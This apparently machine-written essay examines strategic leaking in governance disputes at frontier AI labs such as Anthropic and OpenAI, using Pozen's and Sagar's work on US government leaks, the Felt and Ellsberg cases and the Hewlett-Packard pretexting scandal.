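# Strategic leaking in disputes over the governance of frontier AI labs

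## Leaks, plants and whistleblowing, and who holds power in an AI lab

A strategic leak is confidential information that someone gives a journalist without the organisation's approval, choosing what to reveal and when, to influence a decision or a contest for power. Government officials have long done this, and people in and around frontier AI labs now do it too. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. Staff, executives, directors and the parties that bargain with these companies disagree about safety, which models to release and who should be in charge, and the public sometimes first learns of a disagreement from an unnamed source in a newspaper.

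On 28 September 2026, for example, Reuters described Anthropic's unpublished prospectus for its initial public offering. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of one of the Reuters stories, attributes the details to a copy of the filing "seen by Reuters". Under the plan, the seven co-founders would hold 50.1% of the votes through a new company called Founder LLC, and buyers of ordinary shares might have little practical influence. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic filed the prospectus publicly on 26 October. The details would have come out anyway, but the source made them public four weeks earlier, which gave people more time to argue about founder control.

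Readers can't tell from the phrase "seen by Reuters" who the source was. It may have been an investor or employee who disliked the terms, someone at the company who wanted the awkward part to be old news by the time the shares went on sale, or someone with another motive.

### Telling one kind of disclosure from another

The law professor Pozen (2013) found no settled definition of a leak when he studied leaks from the US government in *The Leaky Leviathan*. His working definition is a targeted disclosure by an insider (an employee, former employee or contractor) to a member of the media, outside any formal process and with an expectation of anonymity, of confidential information that law, policy or convention normally keeps from release. A signed memoir doesn't count because its author is not anonymous. The definition applies fairly well to companies, although there it is usually a contract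 that forbids disclosure, rather than secrecy law. Some writers use "leak" in a stricter sense, which also requires that nobody in charge approved the disclosure, while in everyday use the word covers any anonymous disclosure.

A plant is an anonymous disclosure that the organisation's leaders have approved. William Daley, once President Obama's chief of staff, said, "I'm all for leaking when it's organized." Plants are hard to recognise from outside. In 2012 American newspapers used unnamed officials to describe a secret CIA drone programme in Yemen, and several reported that the Yemeni government had consented to the strikes, a detail that suited the administration. Pozen treats these stories as plants for the sake of argument, but concedes that an outsider has no solid basis for saying so.

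Pozen uses the term "pleak" for a disclosure that falls between a leak and a plant because its approval is partial or unclear. The typical case is a senior official who has her agency's permission to discuss a subject with a reporter, but not clearance for the particular things she tells him. To place a disclosure on the scale, Pozen asks how close the speaker is to the president, how well the disclosure matches what the president wants, and whether the president, if he wanted the information out, would accept this person releasing it in this way. The same test works for a company if the chief executive takes the president's place. For example, a head of product with permission to brief a reporter about a launch might mention in passing that the safety tests ran late. Even the head of product may not know whether the company approved that disclosure.

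Plants can be harder to tell from leaks in an AI lab because its board and chief executive can be at odds. If a director approves a disclosure that the chief executive would have forbidden, the director could reasonably call it a plant and the chief executive could reasonably call it a leak.

A counter-leak is a leak meant to rebut or neutralise an earlier one, and it can appear in the same article as the original leak. In June 2012 David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported that the US government was partly responsible for Stuxnet, a computer virus that attacked Iranian nuclear facilities. Pozen suspects that the story followed a sequence common in such reporting. A journalist collects fragments, some from leaks, and tells the White House that a story is coming. Officials then decide to cooperate so that they can supply context and limit the damage. In the published article, the leak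 and the response both come from unnamed officials.

Whistleblowing means disclosing suspected wrongdoing or danger, to an authority or to the public, in order to have it corrected, though statutes define it more narrowly. Because it is defined by its purpose, whistleblowing can be done openly. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned to draw attention to what the researcher considered irresponsible AI development, according to the Ukrainian report *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Sizov, 2026). Everyone could see who was speaking and what the speaker had given up. If the same person had anonymously given the same warning to a reporter, it would have been both whistleblowing and a leak, and to outsiders it would have looked much like a complaint from a colleague who had lost an argument about the budget.

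Some apparent leaks come from public material. Pozen notes that angry officials often suspect betrayal when a journalist has only pieced such material together. The same can happen to a company. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, for example, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked out who elects each of Anthropic's directors largely by reading the company's certificate of incorporation.

### Why people leak

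Most writers on the subject borrow their list of motives for leaking from Stephen Hess, who set out six in a 1984 book on the American government and the press. An ego leak satisfies the source's sense of importance. For example, an engineer at a lab might tell a reporter how large the next model is because they enjoy being the one who knows. A goodwill leak is a favour to the reporter, who may return it some day. A policy leak is meant to help, hurt or alter a plan, such as a launch date. An animus leak settles a grudge or embarrasses somebody. A source uses a trial balloon to see who objects to a proposal. A whistleblower leak reveals what the source considers an abuse, and it is the only one of the six that Hess associated mainly with career staff.

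Pozen adds three more kinds of leak. Rival agencies or camps leak against each other to strengthen their own position, officials leak to counter other leaks, and some people leak through carelessness, because they did not know the information was confidential or were not paying attention. Any theory about the purpose of a careless leak will be wrong, because nobody planned it.

Nobody really knows which motive is most common. Hess guessed that it was ego. Former officials and academics give more weight to policy leaks. Researchers at Harvard's Kennedy School surveyed senior US officials in the mid-1980s, and the officials' usual justifications included correcting false information and drawing attention to an issue. But people explaining their own leaks tend to cite a respectable motive rather than vanity, so the survey does little to refute Hess.

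A leaker can also have several motives at once, as Hess pointed out. A safety researcher might tell a reporter about a skipped test because the danger is real, because a delay would help the researcher's own team, and because the researcher resents a manager's rudeness. The source may be only dimly aware of that last motive. Evidence of a selfish motive therefore does not show that the warning was false. Even a sincere source can give an incomplete warning. A leak can be accurate in every word and still mislead if the source picked it from a larger body of material that the audience cannot see, a practice called selective disclosure.

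People trying to identify a leaker usually ask who gains from the leak, but an episode at OpenAI shows how this can mislead. The news outlet The Information had published an article about supposed new model designs that would make it harder to follow a model's reasoning and catch bad behaviour. Safety researchers look like the obvious suspects for such a leak. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (October 2026), Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, denied being the source. They added that the article had undermined their own work to get several companies to agree on limits to such designs. People in their position would be expected to deny the leak whether or not they were responsible. Their point about motive is more persuasive, because publicity can harm talks between competitors, which gives a person who cares about the outcome reason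 to keep quiet. Someone with the same worries but no part in the talks might still have seen reason to leak.

### How a reporter handles an anonymous source

A reporter and a source first agree on how the reporter may use what the source says. On the record, the reporter may quote the source by name. Not for attribution means the reporter may quote the source's words but describe the source only in general terms, often in a phrase they agree on. On background, the reporter may usually use the substance but not direct quotes. On deep background, the reporter typically uses the information only to understand the story and to find other people who will confirm it. Off the record means not for publication. Journalists and officials use these labels inconsistently, so a careful reporter spells out the terms before the source starts talking.

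Many newsrooms also want a second source or a document to corroborate an anonymous claim before they print it. A senior editor often learns the source's name, which makes it harder for a reporter to invent a source. Corroboration guards against errors like *Newsweek*'s in 2005, when it retracted a story about a Qur'an being flushed down a toilet that had relied on one unnamed military source. A second source helps only if they learned the information independently. Two employees who heard about a board meeting from the same director are effectively one source.

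Then the reporter asks the subject of the story for comment. The columnist David Ignatius, whom Pozen cites, says good reporters assemble a story in pieces and then tell senior officials that it will run whether or not they cooperate. Reporters do this partly to be fair and partly to gain leverage. When officials told Sanger that an Iranian nuclear matter was too classified to discuss, he replied that it would no longer be so in a few hours, after the paper had published. The request lets the organisation correct errors. It also warns officials, who can then argue for a delay, ask the paper to withhold a detail (papers have sometimes agreed) or have their own people give reporters another version anonymously. Both camps may therefore have contributed to the published article.

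"People familiar with the matter" means that more than one person spoke and that the reporter believes they are in a position to know. Readers can't tell whether these people were in the room, read the minutes or heard about it secondhand. They could be employees, directors, investors, lawyers or former staff with a grievance, and they could be speaking with the chief executive's encouragement. The reporter may not know whether they have that encouragement either. Several leading national security journalists told Pozen that they often do not know, and could not realistically find out, what authorisation their sources have. Pozen observes that American papers prefer "administration officials" to "White House officials", and the vaguer phrase makes a plant harder to spot, as does "a person close to the company" in coverage of a lab.

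An account of a private conversation does not by itself show who supplied it, even when few people were present. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*, a story about a dispute over safety, opens with a phone call in August 2026 in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Denise Dresser, then its chief revenue officer, that her time there was ending. Two people were on the call, but either could have described it to colleagues, family or a lawyer, any of whom could have told someone else.

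### Who can decide what

Leakers try to influence decisions, so it matters who makes them. Anthropic explains in its account of its own governance that in an ordinary corporation, the board of directors selects and oversees the leadership, especially the chief executive, and the leadership hires and manages everyone else. In a lab, the chief executive normally decides what to train and when to release it. The board's main power is to replace the chief executive, which is a drastic way to resolve a dispute about one model. Some labs therefore give a safety committee authority over releases.

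Investors provide money, and some can vote, depending on the shares they hold. Large customers bargain through contracts. Governments can regulate labs and sometimes influence how they are governed. OpenAI, for example, restructured in 2025 only after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Staff mostly have no formal say over safety decisions, but a lab cannot run without them and they can organise. Korbak and colleagues mention a petition, Pacing the Frontier, that 394 OpenAI employees signed. People who cannot make a decision themselves, including directors in the minority, have to persuade those who can, and going to a newspaper is one way to do it.

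OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, OpenAI Group. The Group is a public benefit corporation, a company that must advance a stated mission and consider people other than its shareholders. The Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time, although it held only 26% of the shares when the restructuring closed in October 2025. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety across the whole organisation. Sizov reports that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, and the campaign group Not For Private Gain also reads the terms as letting the nonprofit halt a release.

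The two boards have nearly the same members. In 2026 OpenAI Foundation added the bank executives David Vélez and Robin Vince to both. In September it appointed Paul Christiano, who had once led alignment research at OpenAI, to its own board and to the safety committee, but he is only a non-voting observer at the Group. The critical review *OpenAI Report Card* counts eleven Foundation directors and finds that all but two, Christiano and the committee's chair Zico Kolter, also sit on the company's board. It objects that the people who should put the mission ahead of profit are also responsible for the profit. OpenAI argues that separate boards would fragment its governance. A serious clash over safety at OpenAI now seems more likely to set the committee or the staff against management than one board against the other.

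Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too. Stockholders elect some of its directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, five people with no financial stake in the company, elects others. When Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan was joining the board, it said that directors from the Trust now made up a majority. The Trust had four of the seven seats, but by early October 2026 one of them was empty, according to loops. That left three directors from the Trust and three from the stockholders, with the chief executive able to break a tie.

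The prospectus for Anthropic's share sale created five classes of common stock and offered the public one, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The shares were trading by 20 November, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*. The founders have 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, while the Trust still elects most of the board. The Trust can also stop some company decisions, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust takes over only once enough founders have left. If that is right, employees come close to deciding the outcome of a dispute between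 the founders and the Trust, the dispute that would matter most, so everyone involved has a reason to care what employees read.

### Private knowledge and mobile staff

Most of the information behind these decisions stays inside the company. Staff run the tests, management and the committees see the results, and outsiders see what the company publishes. Korbak and colleagues write that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else", and their own work supports this. Korbak, for example, had helped to trace why the reasoning of one family of OpenAI models had become harder to monitor. Labs let some independent evaluators, such as METR, examine their models or incidents, but the lab decides how much they see. Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as grounds for cutting that access.

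Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, urges the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". This is sound advice for outsiders, who have little else to go on, but they cannot verify a near miss, or a test result that management chose to overlook, until someone discloses it. The committee Christiano was joining had not helped with this. Sizov notes that Kolter had made no public comment on the company's recent safety incidents. Without official comment, an anonymous account may be the only one available, and it gets more weight than it would if people could check it.

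Researchers with inside knowledge can also change employers. Korbak worked at Anthropic before OpenAI; Wang came from Britain's AI Security Institute and Balesni from Apollo Research, a group that studies misaligned AI. An American official who loses a security clearance over a leak has generally also lost the job and much of their career. A researcher dismissed by one lab may find work at a rival, so the threat of dismissal should deter researchers less. Mobility also gives them an alternative to leaking, because they can resign and speak openly, as the Anthropic researcher did in September. It also means there are more suspects when something leaks, because former colleagues at a competitor may know a good deal about a lab's plans. It is less clear how much protection mobility gives. Korbak and colleagues wrote that after the October dismissals, people still at OpenAI had become afraid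 to speak.

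## Why governments condemn leaks and live with them

American presidents have complained about leakers since at least Woodrow Wilson. The Espionage Act of 1917 and other statutes cover almost any deliberate disclosure of classified information to a reporter. Yet when Pozen counted the prosecutions in 2013, he found about a dozen in the 96 years since Congress passed the Act, eight of them under President Obama. He argues that leaders tolerate leaks partly because they benefit from them. If something similar holds in companies, a chief executive's anger about leaks is poor evidence of wanting them to stop.

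### How much leaking, and how little punishment

Whether a dozen prosecutions is a lot depends on how many leaks there were. Nobody has a good count, but Pozen draws on several attempts. The Harvard survey of the mid-1980s went to hundreds of current and former officials at the level of assistant secretary and above, plus a few members of Congress. Half replied, and 42% of respondents said they had at least once felt it appropriate to leak to the press. The researchers read this as an admission of having leaked and thought the true share was probably higher. But the survey didn't ask about classified information, so some of these officials may have leaked only unclassified details, such as budget figures.

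Leon Sigal, who studied how newspapers get their stories, found a much smaller number. He examined two weeks of front pages from the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* in each of five years between 1949 and 1969, and counted 2.3% of the stories on national or foreign affairs as relying mainly on leaks. He used a very strict test, counting a story only if no other paper had the information and later articles, memoirs or recollections showed that it came from a leak. Since most leakers never admit it in a memoir, his figure is better read as a minimum.

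The Senate's intelligence committee counted 147 disclosures of classified information in eight leading newspapers in the first six months of 1986, or between five and six a week. The committee never published the study, so outsiders can't check how it identified classified information in the articles. It attributed only 9% of the leaks to Congress, but as a committee of Congress it had an interest in a low figure.

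These numbers can't be combined into a rate, but leaks outnumber prosecutions by so much that an exact rate hardly matters. Pozen puts the share of leaks that led to an indictment below 0.3%, even if one counts only those that intelligence agencies reported to the Justice Department or that officials otherwise documented in public. The usual list of prosecutions in 2013 had eleven cases, though he thinks a looser definition might double that number.

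### Why leaders might want some leaks

Officials usually say that leakers are too hard to catch and too awkward to prosecute. Dozens or hundreds of people may know a given secret, reporters combine fragments from several sources, and a trial can force the government to reveal more than the leaker did. Pozen accepts that these difficulties are real but doubts that they explain why so few leakers are prosecuted.

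Reporters usually know who their sources are, and the courts have let prosecutors demand that reporters testify. In the early 1970s the Justice Department adopted rules making such demands a last resort, though no statute required it to. The FBI also did better than its reputation when it tried to find leakers. Between 2005 and 2009 it opened 26 investigations into leaks reported by intelligence agencies and identified suspects in 14. It presumably chose the more promising cases, so it would probably have had less success with the rest. To keep secrets from coming out at trial, Congress passed a law in 1980 that lets judges shield classified evidence. Prosecutors first used it in a leak trial in 1985 and won on every count, but they made little use of it in leak cases for the next two decades.

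Pozen's best evidence concerns punishments that don't require a trial. An agency can suspend or dismiss an employee, or revoke a security clearance, with little publicity. Government auditors reviewed 68 leak investigations that the Defense Department had conducted between 1975 and 1982, and saw no sign that anyone had lost a position of trust. When Pozen filed freedom-of-information requests for agencies' own records, the Departments of Energy, State and the Treasury and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found no record of any sanction for leaking to the media. The lack of records doesn't prove that nobody was punished, and several other agencies, including the FBI, had not yet replied. Difficulty identifying leakers would hamper internal inquiries too, but fear of a public trial can't explain why agencies made so little use of punishments that don't require one.

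Leaders also turned down chances to be stricter. President Reagan planned to make wider use of lie detectors and to limit officials' contacts with reporters, but his secretary of state announced that nobody in his department would take a lie-detector test, and the plan lasted three weeks. In 2000 President Clinton vetoed a bill that would have made it a crime to knowingly disclose any classified information, because he worried that it would discourage officials from giving legitimate briefings.

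If the government prosecuted a dozen leakers every year and scared off most of the others, nearly every anonymous official in the newspapers would be speaking with the White House's permission, and everyone would know it. The president could no longer float an idea and disown it, or let the public know about the drone programme in Yemen without formally acknowledging it. Approved disclosures stay useful because readers can't tell them from unapproved ones. As Pozen puts it, "Plants need to be watered with leaks." He loosely compares the effect to a mixed strategy in game theory, in which a player is deliberately unpredictable, as when a tennis player varies the direction of serves.

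Pleaks, disclosures with partial or unclear approval, suggest a more practical reason for restraint. Pozen thinks they outnumber true leaks and that senior people make most of them. An investigator can't tell in advance who approved what, so an inquiry may implicate the person who demanded it. In the 2000s a special prosecutor tried to find out who had revealed that Valerie Plame worked for the CIA. A *New York Times* reporter spent 85 days in jail for refusing to testify, and a jury convicted the vice-president's chief of staff, Lewis Libby, of perjury and obstruction of justice. Officials who brief reporters as part of their job have little wish for more inquiries like that one.

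Officials who go too far may still be shouted at, dropped from meetings or moved to an obscure post. In effect, Pozen writes, senior officials work under a loose standard (don't do serious harm to the country or the president's agenda), while their juniors have a flat rule against disclosing anything. Exclusion from meetings is no threat to someone like Chelsea Manning, the army private who gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 diplomatic cables, because she never attended them. The formal penalties therefore matter most for people near the bottom.

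Pozen argues that many powerful people benefit from leaking overall, even though they hate particular leaks, so nobody puts much effort into ending it. He doesn't claim that any president designed this arrangement. His explanation is more believable than a secret plan, but it is also harder to test.

### Sagar's reply

In *Creaky Leviathan*, a response to Pozen, the political scientist Rahul Sagar accepts most of what Pozen says about pleaks. He also points out that plants may not break the law, since presidents and their agents can argue that they have the right to disclose what they like. Excluding plants makes the lack of prosecutions somewhat less mysterious.

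Sagar's main objection concerns true leaks. He doubts that sparing the people responsible does much to disguise plants, because informed readers can often guess the source from whose interests a story serves. Senator John McCain and several commentators concluded that the White House was behind the drone stories, and a foreign intelligence service could make the same kind of guess. Even if some uncertainty remains, it seems too small a benefit to justify letting someone expose the methods of the National Security Agency. Sagar can't see which leader benefits from a leak like that. The informal penalties that Pozen describes barely reach the junior staff, who tend to be responsible for the worst leaks.

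Sagar thinks governments hold back from pursuing leakers because they have to. If the Justice Department routinely demanded reporters' sources, leakers would go to publishers abroad, as Edward Snowden did when he took his documents to the *Guardian*. Lie detectors are too unreliable to solve the problem. In 2013 the department obtained the phone records of Associated Press journalists after the agency had published details of a bomb plot against the White House's wishes, and the newspaper industry was angry at the department. Pozen had compared a leaky government to one that chooses not to enforce its laws. Sagar compares it to a guard dog that has learned that its owner, the public, will kick it for biting trespassers.

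People who have worked on leak cases tend to agree with Sagar. The Intercept (2021) quotes George Tenet, who told Congress in 1997 that the CIA reported leaks to the attorney general every week and that prosecutors never won a case. A former senior FBI official told the outlet that too many people usually have access to the leaked information, and that the bureau hates the bad press. Tenet's complaint is hard to reconcile with the idea that the government is content to let leaks happen. But the CIA is unusual because, according to Pozen, it and the National Security Agency file most of the reports, while other departments that handle defence secrets file hardly any. So Sagar's explanation fits the intelligence agencies fairly well, and Pozen's fits the departments that never asked for an investigation.

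Britain offers a partial check on whether American distrust of the state explains why so few leakers are prosecuted, since it has no First Amendment and its courts can more readily block publication. But by Pozen's count, British prosecutors brought leak-related charges under the Official Secrets Act against only twelve people between 1990 and 2013. A British committee found that most leaks were political in origin and came mainly from ministers and their advisers. Because Britain had similarly few prosecutions, American distrust of the state can't be the whole explanation.

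Sagar also doubts that anyone can say whether tolerating leaks has been good for the government or the public. Leaks about Vietnam and Iraq may have damaged trust in presidents, and selective disclosures had helped bring about both wars. The harm from a leak also often stays secret. Pozen largely concedes this point. He claims to explain the system and says that it resists a simple verdict.

### The record since 2013

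Pozen predicted that the run of leak prosecutions under Obama would die down, because a sustained crackdown would do presidents too much harm. But prosecutions did not fall to anywhere near their earlier level. The Intercept counts eight people prosecuted for leaking classified information to the press in Donald Trump's first term, about the same number as under Obama, and around three in all the years before Obama. By September 2024, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Obama and Trump administrations had charged more press sources under the Espionage Act than all their predecessors combined.

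Prosecutors brought at least four more cases in 2026. In January they indicted Aurelio Luis Perez-Lugones, a Pentagon systems administrator, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *DOD contractor charged with leaking classified documents to reporter* (2026). They charged Courtney Williams, an army veteran, in April and Ian Brinksman, a CIA contractor, in October. Brinksman allegedly repeatedly opened intelligence reports unrelated to his work and passed information to a journalist, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026). The Dissenter reported that a judge later granted him bail over the government's objection.

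The fourth defendant is James Comey, a former director of the FBI. Prosecutors charged him over a disclosure to the *New York Times* on 5 October 2016, exactly ten years before they filed the case (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, *Former FBI director charged with leaking defense information*, 2026). Comey denies wrongdoing. His lawyers say that the government accuses someone else of actually passing on the information, and that two earlier investigations ended without charges. They asked the court to dismiss the case, and on 30 October the judge questioned them sharply about that request (Deese, *Judge grills Comey lawyers on dismissal bid*, 2026).

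Pozen thought that senior officials were largely safe from prosecution, but Comey's case suggests that they may be safe only while their own side is in power. Comey has been out of government since Trump dismissed him in 2017, and a case against him is unlikely to expose how the current White House deals with reporters.

The government has also targeted reporters more often. Pam Bondi, then attorney general, withdrew the Biden administration's protections for journalists in April 2025 (Radio Free, 2026). By late July 2026 the Justice Department had issued 15 subpoenas and other legal orders to journalists or news outlets in 18 months, nearly all in leak investigations, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Leak hunting with legal orders* (2026). Trump's first administration issued nine in four years, and Biden's issued 13, only one of which concerned a leak. In January 2026 FBI agents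 searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter, and took her phone, smartwatch and two laptops.

These events partly support both Pozen and Sagar. Pozen had said that the government found leakers hard to catch partly because of limits it had placed on itself, and the subpoenas came once an attorney general removed those limits. But the department then met the resistance that Sagar would have expected. In July it withdrew seven subpoenas to the *New York Times* and its reporters at a hearing where the judge made his disapproval clear. Under similar pressure, it had already dropped four subpoenas issued in March to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Post*. Four known prosecutions in a year is also well short of the dozen Pozen had used to illustrate vigorous enforcement.

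Pozen's best-supported claim is that senior officials dislike leak inquiries because they talk to reporters themselves. It fits the agencies' neglect of quiet penalties, and Sagar doesn't dispute it. Pozen's claim that true leaks protect plants is much weaker, since he mostly infers it from how seldom the government enforced the law. His one piece of evidence is that after Obama's prosecutions began, critics started to accuse the White House of hypocrisy whenever an unnamed senior official briefed the press, so the crackdown did make approved disclosures less credible. That shows a drawback of prosecuting leakers, but presidents may not have foreseen it, let alone held back because of it. Sagar's explanation is better for the leaks that do the most damage.

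### Mark Felt and Daniel Ellsberg

Mark Felt, the Watergate source known as Deep Throat, went unpunished for his leaks even though President Nixon heard within months that he was leaking. Felt was one of the FBI's most senior officials when its director, J. Edgar Hoover, died in May 1972, and he hoped to succeed him. Nixon instead chose an outsider, L. Patrick Gray, as acting director, and Felt became Gray's deputy. In June, burglars working for Nixon's re-election campaign broke into the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building. Felt saw the FBI's investigation files and began helping Bob Woodward of the *Washington Post*, on the understanding that the paper would neither name nor quote him. He confirmed some of what the reporters had found, steered them away from mistakes and told them that the burglary was part of a much larger campaign of spying and sabotage. He did not publicly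 identify himself as the source until 2005.

Max Holland argues in his book *Leak* (2012) that Felt was trying to get Gray's job. Stories based on the FBI's own files made Gray look as if he couldn't control the bureau, and Nixon might then have turned to an experienced insider who could. The White House tapes show that Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, had the same theory at the time. In October 1972 he told Nixon that Felt was leaking and guessed that he wanted the top job. Haldeman was only guessing, though, and the leaks were hurting him.

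Others see him more favourably. In *The Secret Man* (2005), Woodward acknowledges that Felt resented Gray's appointment but says he was also protecting the FBI from a White House that was obstructing its work. The historian Beverly Gage, writing in the *Journal of Policy History* in 2012, places him in a long struggle over the bureau's independence. The timing is also a problem for Holland. According to Woodward and Carl Bernstein's *All the President's Men* (1974), Deep Throat was still helping in November 1973, when he told Woodward that someone had deliberately erased parts of the tapes. Felt had left the FBI that June and had no prospect of running it, so by then he may have acted on a grudge or on principle, but hardly out of ambition for the post. He did not consistently oppose official lawbreaking, however. In 1980 a jury convicted him of authorising illegal searches of the homes of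 people connected to a radical group, though President Reagan later pardoned him.

Felt probably both wanted the job and thought the White House was corrupting an investigation. His disclosures were valuable whichever motive mattered more, because the burglary and the cover-up were real. But his contribution is easy to exaggerate. The journalist Edward Jay Epstein argued in 1974 that investigators, prosecutors and Congress had uncovered most of the scandal. The leaks mattered most in the autumn of 1972, when prosecutors had charged only the burglars and two organisers, and reporters at the *Post* kept asking who else was involved.

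Nixon left Felt alone because Haldeman warned that if they moved against Felt, he would reveal everything he knew, which was more or less everything the FBI knew.

Daniel Ellsberg's disclosure a year earlier was different. Ellsberg had worked on the Pentagon's secret history of decision-making in Vietnam, came to believe that the war was wrong and photocopied the study. He tried to interest members of Congress before he gave it to the *New York Times*, which began publishing extracts in June 1971. The study, known as the Pentagon Papers, ran to about 7,000 pages. Pozen calls a disclosure on that scale a general leak, as opposed to a specific leak about one matter. He knows of no senior American policymaker who has been accused of a general leak. Senior people can make themselves heard without handing over documents. Large leaks tend to come from people who have broken with the institution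 and don't expect to advance in it.

Someone who distrusted Ellsberg could still read the documents, whereas Felt's information reached the public only through the *Post*, which vouched for a source it wouldn't name. But even Ellsberg was selective, holding back four volumes on diplomacy because he thought publishing them could do serious harm.

The government tried to stop the newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, but the Supreme Court ruled that it had not met the heavy burden of justifying such a ban. Prosecutors also charged Ellsberg under the Espionage Act, but in 1973 a judge threw out the case because of government misconduct. A White House unit created to stop leaks had burgled the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist, and two of the men who organised that burglary, Howard Hunt and Gordon Liddy, later planned the one at the Watergate. Nixon's efforts to punish the leak hurt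 him far more than anything in the Papers, which dealt with earlier presidents' decisions.

### What carries over to a company

A company can't prosecute anyone. It can sue an employee for breaking a confidentiality agreement, or complain to prosecutors if it believes someone has stolen trade secrets, but it can't send FBI agents to a reporter's house. Much of the restraint Pozen set out to explain is a government's choice not to use such powers, so it doesn't apply to companies.

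Labs can punish leakers more easily than government agencies can. Most private employees in the United States work at will, so their employer can dismiss them without proving misconduct, although some statutes forbid dismissal for particular reasons. American agencies had comparable penalties but had to follow more procedure to impose them, and they seldom used them against leakers. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 over their handling of sensitive information shows that labs do sometimes punish people. Nobody can say how often labs let a leak pass, because freedom-of-information law doesn't cover their personnel files. There are no counts like Pozen's for companies, so any claim that labs secretly tolerate leaks has to rest on a few episodes.

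Commercial secrets give companies a stronger motive to be strict about leaks. If an engineer reveals how a lab trains its models, rivals can copy the method and the lab can't get its advantage back. Executives probably have no use for a leak like that. Leaks about safety or control disputes are different because they embarrass the lab without helping its competitors, and one side inside the company may well want the information out. A lab could reasonably hunt for whoever leaked a training method but do very little about someone who described a board dispute.

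The comparison between governments and AI labs is strongest for senior people who talk to reporters. A lab's executives, directors and major investors know journalists, have positions to defend and can often claim that speaking to the press is part of their role. An executive who orders a search for the source of a story may find that it was a colleague, or a director with the power to dismiss that executive. Because a lab's board and chief executive may disagree about what to disclose, investigators could identify the source and still not know whether that person had permission to speak.

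Pozen's idea that plants need leaks probably applies to companies too, though more weakly. If a lab were known never to leak, readers would treat every friendly remark from "a person close to the company" as a press release. But a company needs the disguise less than a president dealing with foreign governments does, because it can openly publish most of what it wants people to believe. Haldeman's worry about Felt also applies, since a researcher dismissed by a lab still knows its secrets and has one less reason to keep quiet.

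## Leaks in technology companies before the AI labs

Hewlett-Packard in 2005 and 2006, Google in 2018 and Facebook in 2021 had well-documented disputes over leaks before the AI labs did. The source at Hewlett-Packard was a director. Most of the sources at Google stayed anonymous, while at Facebook a former employee supplied the documents and then gave her name.

### Hewlett-Packard

In January 2005 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that directors of the computer maker Hewlett-Packard (HP) were unhappy with the chief executive, Carly Fiorina. They dismissed her about two weeks later. Patricia Dunn, who then became chair, tried to find out who was talking to reporters. She testified that other directors had asked her to, according to *Hewlett-Packard's Pretexting Scandal* (2006), the transcript of a September 2006 hearing of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. She argued that leaks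 destroy the trust a board depends on and give some shareholders an unfair advantage. Tom Perkins, a venture capitalist who chaired the committee responsible for board appointments, knew about the inquiry but wanted it to end in a private warning at most.

The first inquiry, from April to August 2005, did not identify the leaker. In January 2006 the news site CNET described a board retreat and some of HP's long-term plans, and HP opened a second inquiry, which identified George Keyworth, a long-standing director and former science adviser to President Reagan. Dunn testified that leaks that month also concerned another listed company, CSC, and may have moved its share price by as much as 8%. When Keyworth resigned in September 2006, he acknowledged speaking to CNET but said that HP's press office had often asked him to talk to reporters and that he had revealed nothing damaging. HP conceded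 that he had been trying to help the company, though without going through the proper channels, so his disclosure was probably what Pozen calls a pleak.

The investigators impersonated directors, employees and journalists to get their call records from phone companies, a practice known as pretexting. They also followed people, sent a reporter an email with hidden tracking software and discussed placing spies in newsrooms. Dunn testified that they had obtained her records too.

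Some people inside HP objected. In February 2006 Vince Nye, who worked in security, wrote that the method was "unethical at the least, and probably illegal" and asked his manager to stop it. A week earlier that manager had explained the ruse to Kevin Hunsaker, the ethics lawyer who ran the inquiry day to day, and Hunsaker had replied, "I shouldn't have asked." Company lawyers told the worried investigators that everything was legal. Ed Whitfield, the subcommittee's chairman, said the only legal opinion he could find came from the private investigator's own lawyer, and that a law clerk had written it. Dunn said there was a second memo and that she had believed the phone records were publicly available. The private investigator said he had told her about the impersonation, but she denied that he had.

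The board heard the results on 18 May 2006. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2007) describes the meeting. After 90 minutes of argument, the directors voted by secret ballot to ask Keyworth to resign, and he refused. Perkins, who believed that Dunn had agreed to settle the matter privately, resigned immediately. HP announced his departure without giving the reason. Perkins then found out that HP had obtained his phone records, according to JURIST's *HP executives to testify before Congress on ‘pretexting’* (2006), and began pressing the company to explain itself publicly. HP did so in September, and the scandal followed.

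Within a month, Dunn, two other directors and at least three senior executives had lost their positions over the scandal, as Gordon (2006) reported in *Fingers point elsewhere in hearing on HP scandal*. HP's general counsel resigned on the morning of the hearing and, like every other witness on the first panel, declined to testify. HP paid California $14.5 million to settle a civil case, and Congress made it a federal crime to obtain phone records by deception. The SEC found that HP should have told investors why Perkins left but did not fine the company, as Parloff (2007) noted in *HP settles with SEC in dispute arising from leak probe*.

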